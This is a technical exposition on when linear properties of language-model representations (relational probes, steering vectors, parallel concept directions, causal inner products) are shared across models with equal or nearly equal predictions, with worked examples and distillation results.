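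The equivalence requires the probe to match the model's probabilities. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) also defines a weak form, which only requires the probe to pick the model's most probable reply. If the probe gives "past" a probability of 99% and the model gives it 98%, the weak form can hold but the strong form fails. The weak form does not imply relational linearity. For example, if the log-ratio of "yes" to "no" were (2f1 − 1)³, a probe with the score 2f1 − 1 would always pick the model's more probable reply, because a number and its cube have the same sign. But the log-ratio would not be a linear function of the embedding.

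### Whose answers does the probe predict?

A relational probe for truth predicts how the model would answer if asked whether a sentence is true. It needs a set of contexts and a question but no human labels. Most linear probes in interpretability research predict human labels instead. For truth, researchers typically collect sentences that people have labelled true or false and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the model's vectors.

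The two targets are the same only when the model answers correctly. Valer and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 did slightly worse at telling subjective from objective sentences than a rule that always gives the more common label, yet a linear probe of its middle layers could reproduce most of its replies. The success of a relational probe is therefore not evidence that the model has the concept named in the question. Conversely, a probe trained on labels might recover the truth of a sentence from a model that gives the wrong answer when asked.

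Relational probes suit the identifiability theorems because their targets are the model's own probabilities, which equivalent models share by definition. Human labels come from outside the model, so a claim about a probe trained on them also depends on who labelled the texts and which texts they chose.

### Steering

Researchers steer a language model by adding a vector v to its internal representation to change its output. For example, if v is the average difference between Italian and English embeddings, adding it to f("The king sits on the") might change the most probable next word from "throne" to "trono". Adding v to an embedding changes the log-ratio of the probability of "trono" to that of "throne" by v·(g(trono) − g(throne)), whatever the context.

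The relational definition asks for a vector that changes the answer to one question without affecting the answers to others. Suppose that a model linearly represents a query q0 on Γ0 and other queries q1, …, qm on Γ1, …, Γm. It has relational steering for q0 relative to the others if there is a vector v such that

P_Γ0 R_q0 v ≠ 0, and P_Γj R_qj v = 0 for j = 1, …, m.

Marconato and colleagues give the example of asking whether the previous sentence is in English, whether it is in Italian, and whether it contains a plus sign. A steering vector for the first question would change only that answer, so it would move an English sentence towards some language other than Italian and keep any plus sign.

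Each yes/no question has a probe direction w_j = R_qjᵀ(g(yes) − g(no)), and v must be perpendicular to w1, …, wm but not to w0. Such a v exists exactly when w0 is not a weighted sum of the other directions. In general, v exists exactly when Γ_q0 does not lie inside the sum Γ_q1 + … + Γ_qm, the set of all vectors formed by adding one vector from each of these subspaces. One such v is any vector in Γ_q0 outside the sum, minus its projection onto the sum.

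Proposition 19 requires only that the union of the subspaces Γ_q1, …, Γ_qm does not cover Γ_q0, a weaker condition that is not sufficient. Let w0 = (1, 1), w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0, 1). The lines spanned by these vectors meet only at the origin, so the proposition's condition holds. But only the zero vector is perpendicular to both w1 and w2, so no vector can change the first answer alone. The proof also chooses v from the part of Γ_q0 outside the union, without making it perpendicular to the other subspaces. With w0 and w1 alone, this would allow v = (1, 1), which changes both answers, whereas v = (0, 1) changes only the first.

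The corrected condition limits how many answers can be steered separately. Suppose each of several yes/no questions has a vector that changes its answer without changing the others. Then the questions' probe directions must be linearly independent, so a model with d coordinates can have at most d such questions.

This definition describes the answers a probe would read from f(s) + v, which may differ from those the network would give. In a standard transformer, the last layer's output for a token goes only to the output layer and is not used to process later tokens. Adding v to f(s) therefore changes the prediction of the token after s, but if the user then asks q, the network's reply will be the same as before. Steering experiments that change later replies have to act on earlier layers, which the definition does not cover.

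### How the definitions relate to the linear representation hypothesis

Park and colleagues formulate the linear representation hypothesis using pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen" (counterfactual pairs). According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Park and colleagues distinguish subspace, measurement and intervention forms of the hypothesis. The relational definitions follow this classification but replace the word pairs with questions.

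| Form | Claim about a concept | Relational counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | All its counterfactual pairs belong to a shared subspace | Log-ratios of token pairs in a subspace can be read from the embedding after a question |
| Measurement | A linear probe can measure it | A linear probe reproduces the model's replies to a question |
| Intervention | Adding a steering vector can change it | Adding a vector changes the probe's answer to one question and not to others |

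Park and colleagues unify their three forms by choosing a suitable inner product. Marconato and colleagues instead derive the relational properties from the single matrix R_q and its offset. Questions can also define concepts that have no natural opposite. Lee and colleagues point out that counterfactual pairs do not fit features such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. But one can still ask a model whether a text mentions the bridge.

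Another distinction, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a 2024 analysis by Smith, is between strong and weak forms of the hypothesis. In the strong form, a network represents all the features it uses as linear directions, and in the weak form it represents some of them that way. Circular representations of the days of the week refute the strong form, since a single counterexample is enough. The weak form is very hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not among the features it covers.

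Lee and colleagues propose that any claim about linear representation should specify the model, layer, feature and data, and whether the feature is merely decodable from the representation or the network uses it to produce its output. A relational linear property is specific in this sense because it concerns one model, its last layer, one query, one subspace of replies and all contexts. A set of contexts that no single matrix and offset can fit would refute it. The property does not settle whether the network uses what the probe decodes. As with steering, a transformer does not use the last layer's f(s) when it computes its reply to a later question.

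### Trivial, paraphrased and meaningless queries

Some queries make the answer independent of the context. An example is "Whatever follows reply with 42". If a model obeys, its probabilities after sq are the same as after q alone, for every context s. The difference f(sq) − f(q) is then perpendicular to every unembedding difference, so

P_G f(sq) = P_G f(q).

This is relational linearity on all of G, with R_q = 0 and r_q = f(q), but it is trivial because the answer comes entirely from the offset r_q. Γ_q contains only the zero vector, so this query has no steering vector.

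Experiments can run into the same problem when a model gives nearly the same reply to every context. Valer and colleagues detect such cases with a score based on entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. They scale entropy to run from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the entropy of the average reply distribution plus the average entropy of the individual distributions. If every context produces the same distribution, the two entropies are equal and the score is 1. If half the contexts produce "yes" with certainty and the other half "no" with certainty, the average distribution has entropy 1, the individual ones have entropy 0, and the score is 0. A good probe result means little when the score is close to 1.

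Paraphrases raise a different difficulty, because a model can embed two versions of a question differently and even answer them differently. For example, "Is the text written in English?" and "Was the text written in (A) English or (B) not?" mean the same thing to a person, but a model may not treat them the same way. Marconato and colleagues therefore define paraphrase relative to a model. Two queries are paraphrases if the log-ratios of their corresponding replies, here "yes" to "no" and "A" to "B", are proportional, with the same nonzero constant β in all contexts. If one log-ratio is a linear function of f(s) plus an offset, so is the other, so a model that linearly represents one query on its replies also linearly represents the other on the corresponding replies. Because β can be negative, this definition can count a question and its negation as paraphrases. But two wordings that a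 person considers interchangeable may not meet the definition, in which case a model can represent one linearly without doing so for the other.

None of the definitions requires the strings to mean anything. If random strings such as "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" were single tokens, the difference between the unembeddings of these two could be parallel in N to the difference between the unembeddings of two others, and Lemma 8 would then apply to them as it does to "easy" and "easiest". A query can also be a random string of characters. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the linear properties people find interesting probably reflect regularities in human writing.

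Relational linearity must hold for every context, including meaningless ones, so a model can satisfy it on all ordinary English sentences and still fail because of its predictions after a string of gibberish. An experiment on sensible sentences can therefore support only a restricted version of the property, which covers every context of the kind sampled.

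## Which linear properties do all equivalent models share, and which do they not?

The identifiability theorems let us rewrite a linear property of one model in terms of an equivalent model's vectors and check whether it still holds. Marconato and colleagues do this for relational linearity in Theorem 14 and for parallel vectors in Theorem 15.

### Relational linearity

Take two distribution-equivalent models that are diverse and have the same dimension, so that f(x) = A f̃(x) for an invertible matrix A. Suppose that the first model linearly represents a query q on a subspace Γ. Then, for every vector γ in Γ and every context s,

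γ·f(sq) = γ·(R_q f(s) + r_q).

Replace f with A f̃ on both sides. Since γ·(Av) = (Aᵀγ)·v for any vector v, the equation becomes

(Aᵀγ)·f̃(sq) = (Aᵀγ)·(A⁻¹R_qA f̃(s) + A⁻¹r_q).

The second model therefore linearly represents q too. Its matrix is A⁻¹R_qA, its offset is A⁻¹r_q, and its subspace consists of the vectors Aᵀγ.

The subspace must change with the coordinates. In an earlier example, adding the question "Is the text written in English?" to a context changed its embedding from (f1, f2) to (f1², 2f1 − 1), whose second coordinate is linear in f1. If a second model uses the coordinates (f1, f2 − f1), its embedding after the question is (f1², 2f1 − 1 − f1²). Neither coordinate is now a linear function of the context's embedding, but their sum is still 2f1 − 1, so the relevant subspace is the line through (1, 1) instead of the second axis.

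Theorem 14 covers equivalent models of any dimensions, diverse or not, but adds two conditions. If the first model linearly represents q on Γ, if Γ lies in N, and if Γ_q = Im(R_qᵀP_Γ) lies in M, then the second model linearly represents q on

Γ̃ = Im(B⁺P_Γ),

where B is the matrix that relates the two models' unembeddings and B⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. The proof makes the same substitution as above. Only the components in the effective subspaces have a linear counterpart in the other model, and the two conditions ensure that the equation involves no others. For diverse models both conditions hold automatically, because M and N are the whole space.

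The proof also shows that Γ̃ lies in Ñ and that the second model's version of Γ_q lies in M̃. The second model thus meets the theorem's conditions, so we can also apply the theorem in the opposite direction. Therefore, among equivalent models, either all have the property with both conditions or none do.

### What the two conditions exclude

The condition that Γ lies in N is mild. Relational linearity already requires Γ to lie in G, and the part of a vector in G outside N adds nothing to γ·f(sq). Replacing Γ with its projection onto N therefore loses no information about the replies.

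The condition on Γ_q is more restrictive. It excludes cases in which the answer to the question depends on a part of f(s) that does not affect the next token after s. Two equivalent models can differ arbitrarily in that part. Marconato and colleagues give an example of two such models, where the part outside M in the first consists of squares of the second's coordinates. An answer that depends linearly on that part in the first model then depends quadratically on the coordinates of the second.

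### The same property without a network

The shared property can be written using only probabilities. Write ℓ(y|x) for the log-ratio of token y to the reference token y0 after the context x. A query with the replies "yes" and "no" has the property if there are fixed numbers c and c_y such that, for every context s,

log [p(yes|sq) / p(no|sq)] = c + Σ c_y ℓ(y|s),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The log-ratio after the question is a fixed affine combination (a weighted sum plus a constant) of the log-ratios before it. For a larger Γ, every log-ratio that Γ covers must have an equation of this form.

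To derive the equation from the theorem's conditions, let u = g(yes) − g(no) and w = R_qᵀu. By relational linearity, the left-hand side equals w·f(s) plus a constant. M is the projection of G onto F, so if w lies in M, it is the projection of some vector v in G. Every embedding lies in F, so w·f(s) = v·f(s). Because v is a weighted sum of unembedding differences, v·f(s) is a weighted sum of log-ratios after s.

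Conversely, if the equation holds for a distribution, then in any model with that distribution, the vector Σ c_y g0(y) and the constant c form a probe that predicts the reply exactly. In the English example, the log-ratio of "yes" to "no" after the question is twice the log-ratio of "Rome" to "Roma" before it, minus 1. Every equivalent model therefore has a probe for this question.

This version of the property also suggests a test that does not require access to the network's internals. One would record the next-token probabilities after many contexts, with and without the question, and fit a linear regression from one set of log-ratios to the other. The table of log-ratios has rank k, the effective complexity, so k suitably chosen tokens suffice as predictors. As with probes, the test is informative only if there are more contexts than fitted parameters, of which there are k + 1.

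The other relational properties follow the same pattern. An exact probe for a set of replies is equivalent to relational linearity on the span of their differences, so equivalent models share it under the same conditions. The definition of a linear subspace sets the log-ratio of two tokens after s equal to a weighted sum of log-ratios after sq plus a constant, so it also depends only on probabilities. If every Γ_q involved lies in M, a steering vector that changes one answer without changing the others has a counterpart in every equivalent model.

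### An example with all, none and some

Suppose every context contains two sentences, each in English or Italian. Let a be 1 if the first sentence is in English and −1 if it is in Italian, and define b the same way for the second. The query q is "Are the two sentences in the same language?", and the product ab is 1 if they are and −1 if not.

In a model with two coordinates, let f(s) = (a, b) and f(sq) = (ab, 1). Let g(yes) − g(no) = (2, 0), and let the g vectors of another pair of tokens differ by (0, 1), so that the model is diverse. The log-ratio of "yes" to "no" after the question is then 2ab. The last column of the table describes a larger model discussed below.

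| First sentence | Second sentence | f(s) = (a, b) | Log-ratio after q | Larger model: (a, b, ab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1, 1) |
| English | Italian | (1, −1) | −2 | (1, −1, −1) |
| Italian | English | (−1, 1) | −2 | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Italian | Italian | (−1, −1) | 2 | (−1, −1, 1) |

No probe can compute this log-ratio from (a, b). Suppose that there were weights w1 and w2 and a constant c with

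w1a + w2b + c = 2ab

for all four contexts. Multiply both sides by ab and add up the four equations. Since a² = b² = 1, the left-hand side becomes the sum of w1b + w2a + c·ab, which is 0 because each of b, a and ab is 1 twice and −1 twice. The right-hand side is the sum of 2a²b², which is 8. The two sides cannot be equal.

The same sum also rules out a probe that only has to identify the more probable reply. Its score would need the same sign as ab in every context. Multiplying the score by ab would then give four positive numbers, but their sum must be 0. Every equivalent model with two coordinates is linearly equivalent to this one, so none of them has either kind of probe.

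Suppose we add a third coordinate, ab, to every embedding and a third coordinate of 0 to every unembedding. The predictions stay the same, but the weights (0, 0, 2) now give an exact probe for the question. The larger model linearly represents q on the first axis, and Γ_q is the third axis. The unembeddings have no third component, so M is the plane of the first two axes and the condition on Γ_q fails. Therefore, only some of the models with this distribution have a probe for the question.

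The outcome changes if the model's next-token predictions before the question also depend on whether the languages match. Suppose "translation" is more probable after two sentences in different languages, and the log-ratio of the probabilities of "translation" and "sentence" after s is −ab. Then f(s)·(g(translation) − g(sentence)) = −ab in any model with this distribution. Multiplying the difference between these two unembeddings by −2 gives the weights of an exact probe, so every equivalent model has one. The distribution now has effective complexity 3, and no model with two coordinates can produce it.

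The trick with the unused coordinate works for any yes/no question. We can set the extra coordinate to the log-ratio of the probabilities that the model will assign to "yes" and "no" after the question. The resulting model makes the same predictions and has an exact probe. So if we allow models of every size and drop the condition on Γ_q, some or all of the equivalent models have a probe. If we consider only probes that read just the part of the embedding in M, or only diverse models of a fixed dimension, then either all equivalent models have a probe or none do.

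### Parallel vectors

Let γ and γ' be vectors in G, and let γ̃ and γ̃' be the corresponding vectors in an equivalent model. By Theorem 15, γ and γ' are parallel in N if and only if γ̃ and γ̃' are parallel in Ñ.

To prove this, start from P_N γ = β P_N γ'. The general identifiability theorem gives P_N γ = B P_Ñ γ̃, and likewise for γ', so

B(P_Ñ γ̃ − β P_Ñ γ̃') = 0.

B is invertible on Ñ, so the vector in brackets must be zero. The two vectors are therefore parallel in Ñ with the same β. Lemma 8 gives the same conclusion for differences between tokens, because proportional log-ratios are a property of the distribution.

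Equivalent models can have different linear properties outside N, as the two superlative steps in the three-dimensional version of the four-word model showed. If two steps are parallel in the full space of one model, they are parallel within the effective subspace of every equivalent model, but may not be parallel in its full space. When equivalent models are diverse and have the same dimension, N is the full space, so steps that are parallel in one model are parallel in the others.

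Researchers often show parallel steps in plots made with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. PCA uses the full vectors, including any parts outside M and N. Marconato and colleagues note that if those parts varied a lot, they would dominate the plot and hide the parallel steps. When a plot shows the steps, the parts that don't affect predictions are probably small.

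### What survives an invertible linear map

Two linearly equivalent models differ by an invertible matrix, so they share exactly the geometric properties that every invertible matrix preserves. Yao and colleagues place uniform scaling between rotations and general invertible matrices because it changes distances but preserves angles.

| Property of one model | Shared by all linearly equivalent models? |
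|---|---|
| Dimension of a subspace; whether it contains another | Yes |
| Rank of a set of vectors | Yes |
| Parallel differences and their ratio β | Yes |
| Linear separability of two sets of texts | Yes |
| Effect of a steering vector on a probe's score | Yes, if both change with the coordinates |
| Angles and cosine similarities | No |
| Lengths, distances and nearest neighbours | No |
| Principal components | No |
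| Result of fitting a probe with a penalty on its weights | No |
| Points on a circle | No, but the points lie on an ellipse |

If a linear probe separates a set of labels in one model, including labels assigned by people, then a linear probe also separates them in any linearly equivalent model. For example, if w·f(x) + b is positive for the texts that people labelled true and negative for the rest, then (Aᵀw)·f̃(x) + b takes the same values in the other model. This may not hold if the models are only distribution-equivalent. If people label the pairs of sentences in the example above as "same language" or "different languages", a linear probe can separate the labels in the larger model but not in the smaller one.

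The weights of a probe and a steering vector are both lists of d numbers, but they change differently between equivalent models. If f = A f̃, weights w become Aᵀw and a steering vector v becomes A⁻¹v. Their dot product stays the same, so steering changes the probe's score by the same amount in both models. Yao and colleagues prove that no nonzero rule converts probes into steering vectors consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates, unless one first chooses an inner product.

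In the four-word model, (0, 1) is both the probe that reads f2 and the steering vector that raises f2 without changing f1. In the second model, with embeddings (f1, f2 − f1), the probe becomes (1, 1) but the steering vector is still (0, 1). Adding this probe to an embedding in the second model raises f1 by 1 and f2 by 2, so it favors "lucky" over "easy" as well as superlatives over plain forms.

If the second coordinate were f2 − tf1 for a large number t, the probe would be (t, 1) and almost perpendicular to the steering vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that this can happen in general under the linear representation hypothesis. It also shows that probe and representation directions must be closely aligned if both have lengths close to 1.

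The way a probe is fitted can make the result depend on coordinates even when the property being measured does not. Probes are often trained with a penalty proportional to the squared length of their weights. In the example, the probe for f2 has squared length 1 in the first model and 2 in the second, so the penalty is twice as large in the second model for the same predictions. The fitted probes can therefore make different predictions. Without the penalty, they would make the same predictions if there were enough data to determine a unique best probe.

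PCA has the same problem. The four unembeddings of the first model form a square, so they vary equally in all directions and PCA finds no preferred direction. In the second model, the first principal component accounts for 87% of the variance. By contrast, computing the difference between the average embeddings of two groups of texts requires no inner product, and this difference changes in the same way as a steering vector.

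Sparse autoencoders write each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Yao and colleagues note that applying an invertible matrix to the whole dictionary leaves each text's list of active directions unchanged. But training minimises the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction, and this distance depends on the coordinates, so two equivalent models may lead to different dictionaries.

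In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) measured the effect in small image classifiers by multiplying a trained network's hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the matrix's inverse. In a network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two images' hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In a network for colour photographs, the average change was 0.05.

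Nearest neighbours also changed. Cain compared each digit image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, and divided the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in either list. The average was 0.72. He describes this as about 28% of neighbours changing, but for lists of ten it corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours, so closer to 16% changed.

Circular representations, such as those of the months in some language models, keep part of their structure. An invertible matrix turns a circle into an ellipse in a two-dimensional plane, and the months stay in the same order around it, but their equal spacing can disappear. If we stretch the circle threefold along one axis, some neighbouring months can be three times as far apart as others. In the studies that Lee and colleagues list, researchers found the circles of days and months in intermediate layers, to which the theorems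 do not apply.

### Restoring angles with the causal inner product

Angles become comparable between models if each model's own vectors determine how to measure them. One example is the inner product that Park and colleagues chose to make independent concepts perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product and estimate it from the covariance of the unembeddings:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the average over the vocabulary of (g(y) − ḡ)(g(y) − ḡ)ᵀ

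and ḡ is the average unembedding. Every token counts equally in these averages, however rare it is. Dividing by the covariance in this way is the same as whitening the unembeddings, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions, and then taking the ordinary dot product. To preserve the model's scores, the embeddings need the opposite rescaling, by Σ^(1/2), which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) applies to steering vectors.

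If two diverse models have the same dimension and the same predictions, the causal inner product gives the same angles in both. Unembedding differences satisfy u = A⁻ᵀũ, so the covariances satisfy Σ = A⁻ᵀΣ̃A⁻¹, and therefore Σ⁻¹ = AΣ̃⁻¹Aᵀ. Substituting gives

uᵀΣ⁻¹v = (ũᵀA⁻¹)(AΣ̃⁻¹Aᵀ)(A⁻ᵀṽ) = ũᵀΣ̃⁻¹ṽ.

The matrix A cancels. Equivalently, any two whitened versions of the same vectors differ only by a rotation or reflection, which preserves inner products, as *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) explains.

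In the second four-word model, the step from "easy" to "lucky" is (1, 0) and the step from "easy" to "easiest" is (1, 1), so the ordinary angle between them is 45 degrees. That model's inverse covariance is Σ̃⁻¹ = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]], and the inner product of the two steps under it is 4 − 4 = 0. Measured this way, the steps are perpendicular, as in the first model, and equal in length.

Without diversity, the method can fail. In the three-dimensional version of the model, the steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest" are (0, 1, 5) and (0, 1, −5). These steps are perpendicular under the causal inner product, although the corresponding steps in the two-dimensional model are equal. This happens because the covariance includes the third coordinate, which has no effect on the predictions.

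Equivalent models can share angles under more than one inner product, so equivalence alone does not determine which one to use. Instead of the causal inner product, Cain suggests one that whitens the hidden states using their covariance over a set of texts. At the last layer, this makes the inner product of two unembedding differences equal to the average product of their log-ratios over the texts. This average also depends only on the distribution and the choice of texts, but it can disagree with the causal inner product. If texts that favor "lucky" over "easy" also tend to favor superlatives, the two steps in the four-word model are not perpendicular under Cain's inner product.

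### Why perpendicular concepts are weak evidence

Whitening can make vectors perpendicular regardless of what they represent. In the three-dimensional model, the unembeddings of the four tokens do not lie in one plane, and whitening always turns four such points into the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Opposite edges of a regular tetrahedron are perpendicular, so any other four words would have given the same result as the superlative steps. In general, if a model with d coordinates has exactly d + 1 tokens whose unembeddings do not all lie in a smaller flat subspace, the causal inner product makes the difference between any two tokens perpendicular to the difference between any two others.

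Real vocabularies are much larger than d, so the effect is only approximate. But if whitened vectors have similar lengths, the cosine similarity between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for a model with 4,096 coordinates. Lee and colleagues report that later work found whitened random vectors to be nearly perpendicular even without causal separability between concepts. The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* likewise concludes that the orthogonality in Park and colleagues' work appears almost everywhere, including where it should not.

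The same difficulty affects Park et al.'s hierarchical prediction that the difference between a concept and its parent, such as "mammal" minus "animal", is perpendicular to the parent. A natural control is to replace the parent with a random concept, whose vector is r. If r is nearly perpendicular to the child concept's vector m, then (m − r)·r is close to −|r|², which is not zero. Lee and colleagues point out that the control then fails the perpendicularity test mainly because r has a nonzero length, so the contrast with the true parent is less informative than it looks.

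The pattern may come from which words occur together, without any special mechanism for hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds nearly perpendicular parent–child differences in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B and shows that co-occurrence statistics can produce the same pattern. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tests directions derived from the causal inner product on 17 models and four language pairs and finds no measurable improvement in carrying concepts from one language to another.

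## Do the theorems apply to trained models, which only nearly agree?

Separately trained language models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. The theorems would still be useful if models that nearly agree had nearly the same linear properties. Whether they do depends on how one measures the disagreement.

### How the assumptions fare

Marconato and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the theorems would apply to trained models. If two models have enough capacity to represent the data distribution exactly, and both reach the highest possible likelihood on unlimited data, then both produce the data distribution and therefore agree with each other. In practice, training can stop short of the optimum, the dimension d limits which distributions a model can express, and perhaps no finite d is enough for human text.

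The theorems can apply without a perfect fit, as long as all the best models make the same predictions. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, use the fact that for fixed unembeddings, each context has a unique best approximation. But models also learn their unembeddings, so the best predictions may not be unique. Suppose there are three contexts and three tokens, and each context favors a different token to the same degree. A model with one coordinate places the tokens on a line, so it can treat all three alike only by making them equally probable in every context, which is not optimal. Swapping the roles of some of the tokens, along with their contexts, therefore gives another optimal model with different predictions.

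Another problem is that no optimal model exists when some continuations have a true probability of zero. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model can always improve its fit by making a token that never occurs in a given context less probable. When training stops, one model may give that token a probability of one in a million and another model one in a billion. The log-ratio between that token and one on which the models agree then differs by 6.9 between the two models.

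The assumption of a shared vocabulary rules out most comparisons between models from different makers. It holds for retrainings of one model, many models within a family, and a student trained to imitate a teacher with the same vocabulary.

By contrast, allowing f and g to be arbitrary functions does little harm to the positive results, because a property shared by all equivalent models is also shared by all equivalent transformers. It matters more for negative results. A model with a cosine wave in an unused coordinate shows that equivalent models can differ, but training may never produce such a model. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may make some equivalent models more likely than others.

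### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

The usual measure of how far one model's predictions are from another's is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single context x, it is

KL = Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p̃(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all tokens, and one then averages over contexts. If the first model is the true source of the text, the KL divergence is exactly the amount by which the second model's training loss exceeds the lowest possible loss.

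Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their embeddings. This is possible because the KL divergence weights each token by its probability. A disagreement about two very improbable tokens hardly affects the KL divergence, but it can greatly change the log-ratio of their probabilities, and the embeddings have to reproduce every log-ratio.

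A small version of their construction shows what can happen to a linear probe. It has four contexts, each with a different most likely next token, and their embeddings are as follows.

| Favored next token | Embedding in model 1 | Embedding in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| bus | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

If each token's unembedding in both models is 10 times the embedding of the context that favors it, both models give the favored token a probability of 99.99% in every context. They differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the other tokens. After the context that favors "cat", "dog" is about 22,000 times as probable as "car" in model 1, and "car" is about 22,000 times as probable as "dog" in model 2. The KL divergence between the models is only 0.00045. If the unembeddings are 20 times the embeddings,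 the divergence falls to about 0.00000004.

In model 1, a linear probe can separate the contexts that favor animals from those that favor vehicles, because the two coordinates sum to 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. No linear probe can do this in model 2, because the embeddings for "cat" and "dog" have their midpoint at the origin, and so do those for "car" and "bus". A probe's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two endpoints, so its score at the origin would have to be both positive and negative.

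Nielsen and colleagues simulated their construction, increasing the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings never rose above 0.001. This correlation is 1 when two sets of vectors are invertible linear transformations of each other and close to 0 when they have almost no linear relation.

They also looked for such rearrangements in image classifiers with two-dimensional representations, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the cluster of truck images lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1,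 so their predictions were not nearly equal. The pair therefore shows that networks can perform similarly with dissimilar representations, but not that networks with nearly equal predictions can have dissimilar representations.

In a synthetic classification task, wider networks learned more similar distributions and more similar representations. The unfavorable cases that the theorem allows may therefore be less common in large networks, but the theorem doesn't imply this.

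### A distance that does limit the differences

To get a guarantee, one has to measure disagreement in a way that counts improbable tokens as much as probable ones. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, do this with the scores f(x)·g(y), also called logits. They first shift the unembeddings so that they average to zero, which changes no probability. If u(x) is the list of all tokens' logits after the context x, the logit distance is

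d_logit = √(average over x of |u(x) − ũ(x)|²).

In the example with animals and vehicles, the logit distance is 14 when the unembeddings have length 10 and 28 when they have length 20. As the unembeddings get longer, the logit distance grows while the KL divergence approaches zero.

The representational distance that Nielsen and colleagues use comes from the proof of the linear theorem. There, d tokens and a reference token gave a matrix U of unembedding differences in one model and Ũ in the other, and the two models' embeddings satisfied f(x) = A f̃(x) with A = (Uᵀ)⁻¹Ũᵀ. When the probabilities are equal, every choice of tokens gives the same A. When they are only close, each choice gives a slightly different matrix and leaves an error f(x) − A f̃(x). The distance d_rep is the root mean square of this error over all contexts and all choices of tokens. For a vocabulary of n tokens,

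d_rep ≤ √(2d / (n − 1)) · d_logit / σ_min.

Here σ_min is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices U. A matrix's smallest singular value is the smallest factor by which it can change a vector's length. Multiplying the error f(x) − A f̃(x) by Uᵀ gives the difference between the two models' log-ratios for the chosen tokens. If the smallest singular value is 0.01, an error of length 1 in the embeddings may produce a difference of length only 0.01 in these log-ratios. Two models that make nearly the same predictions can differ most in directions in which the unembeddings hardly vary.

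The bound is hard to use for a large vocabulary because σ_min is a minimum over all choices of d + 1 tokens. A single pair of tokens with nearly equal unembeddings makes σ_min close to zero. If two tokens have exactly the same unembedding, the theorem does not apply, since it requires every U to be invertible. This requirement is stronger than the diversity condition, which needs only one invertible U.

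A bound on the KL divergence can give a bound on the logit distance, but only if no probability is too small. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ in every context, with τ below 1/3, then

d_logit² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL.

With 32,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/32,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 14 million. Even in this best case, a KL divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that the logit distance is below about 117. Nielsen and colleagues show that no bound can improve the dependence on τ by more than logarithmic terms.

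### Does a student keep the concepts of its teacher?

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the predictions of a teacher, usually by minimising the KL divergence between them. If a linear probe can read a concept from the teacher's embeddings, can another probe read it from the student's?

Nielsen and colleagues prove that it can if the logit distance is small enough. Suppose that a probe on the teacher gives the exact probability of each value of a concept, such as each possible color of a bird's crest. As in the exact case, the probe's scores are weighted sums of the teacher's logits plus constants if the teacher's unembeddings span the space. Applying the same weights and constants to the student's logits gives a probe on the student. Let C be the matrix of these weights and ‖C‖ the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The average KL divergence between the concept's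 probabilities and those of the best probe on the student is then at most

½ ‖C‖² d_logit².

The bound is weakest for concepts that hardly affect the predictions, because a probe for such a concept has to multiply small differences between logits by large weights. If the concept is the teacher's own reply to a question, the result is an approximate version of the shared relational probe. Nielsen and colleagues expect parallel differences to survive a small logit distance too, but they have not analysed that case in depth.

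They tested whether concepts are preserved on SUB, a set of synthetic images of birds from 33 classes. Each image also has one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest color. They trained teachers with ten-dimensional representations to predict both the class and the attribute, then trained students of the same size to match the teachers' predictions. One group of students minimized the KL divergence, another the absolute differences between logits, and a third the squared differences. The results are averages over five teachers and five students per teacher.

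| Model | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

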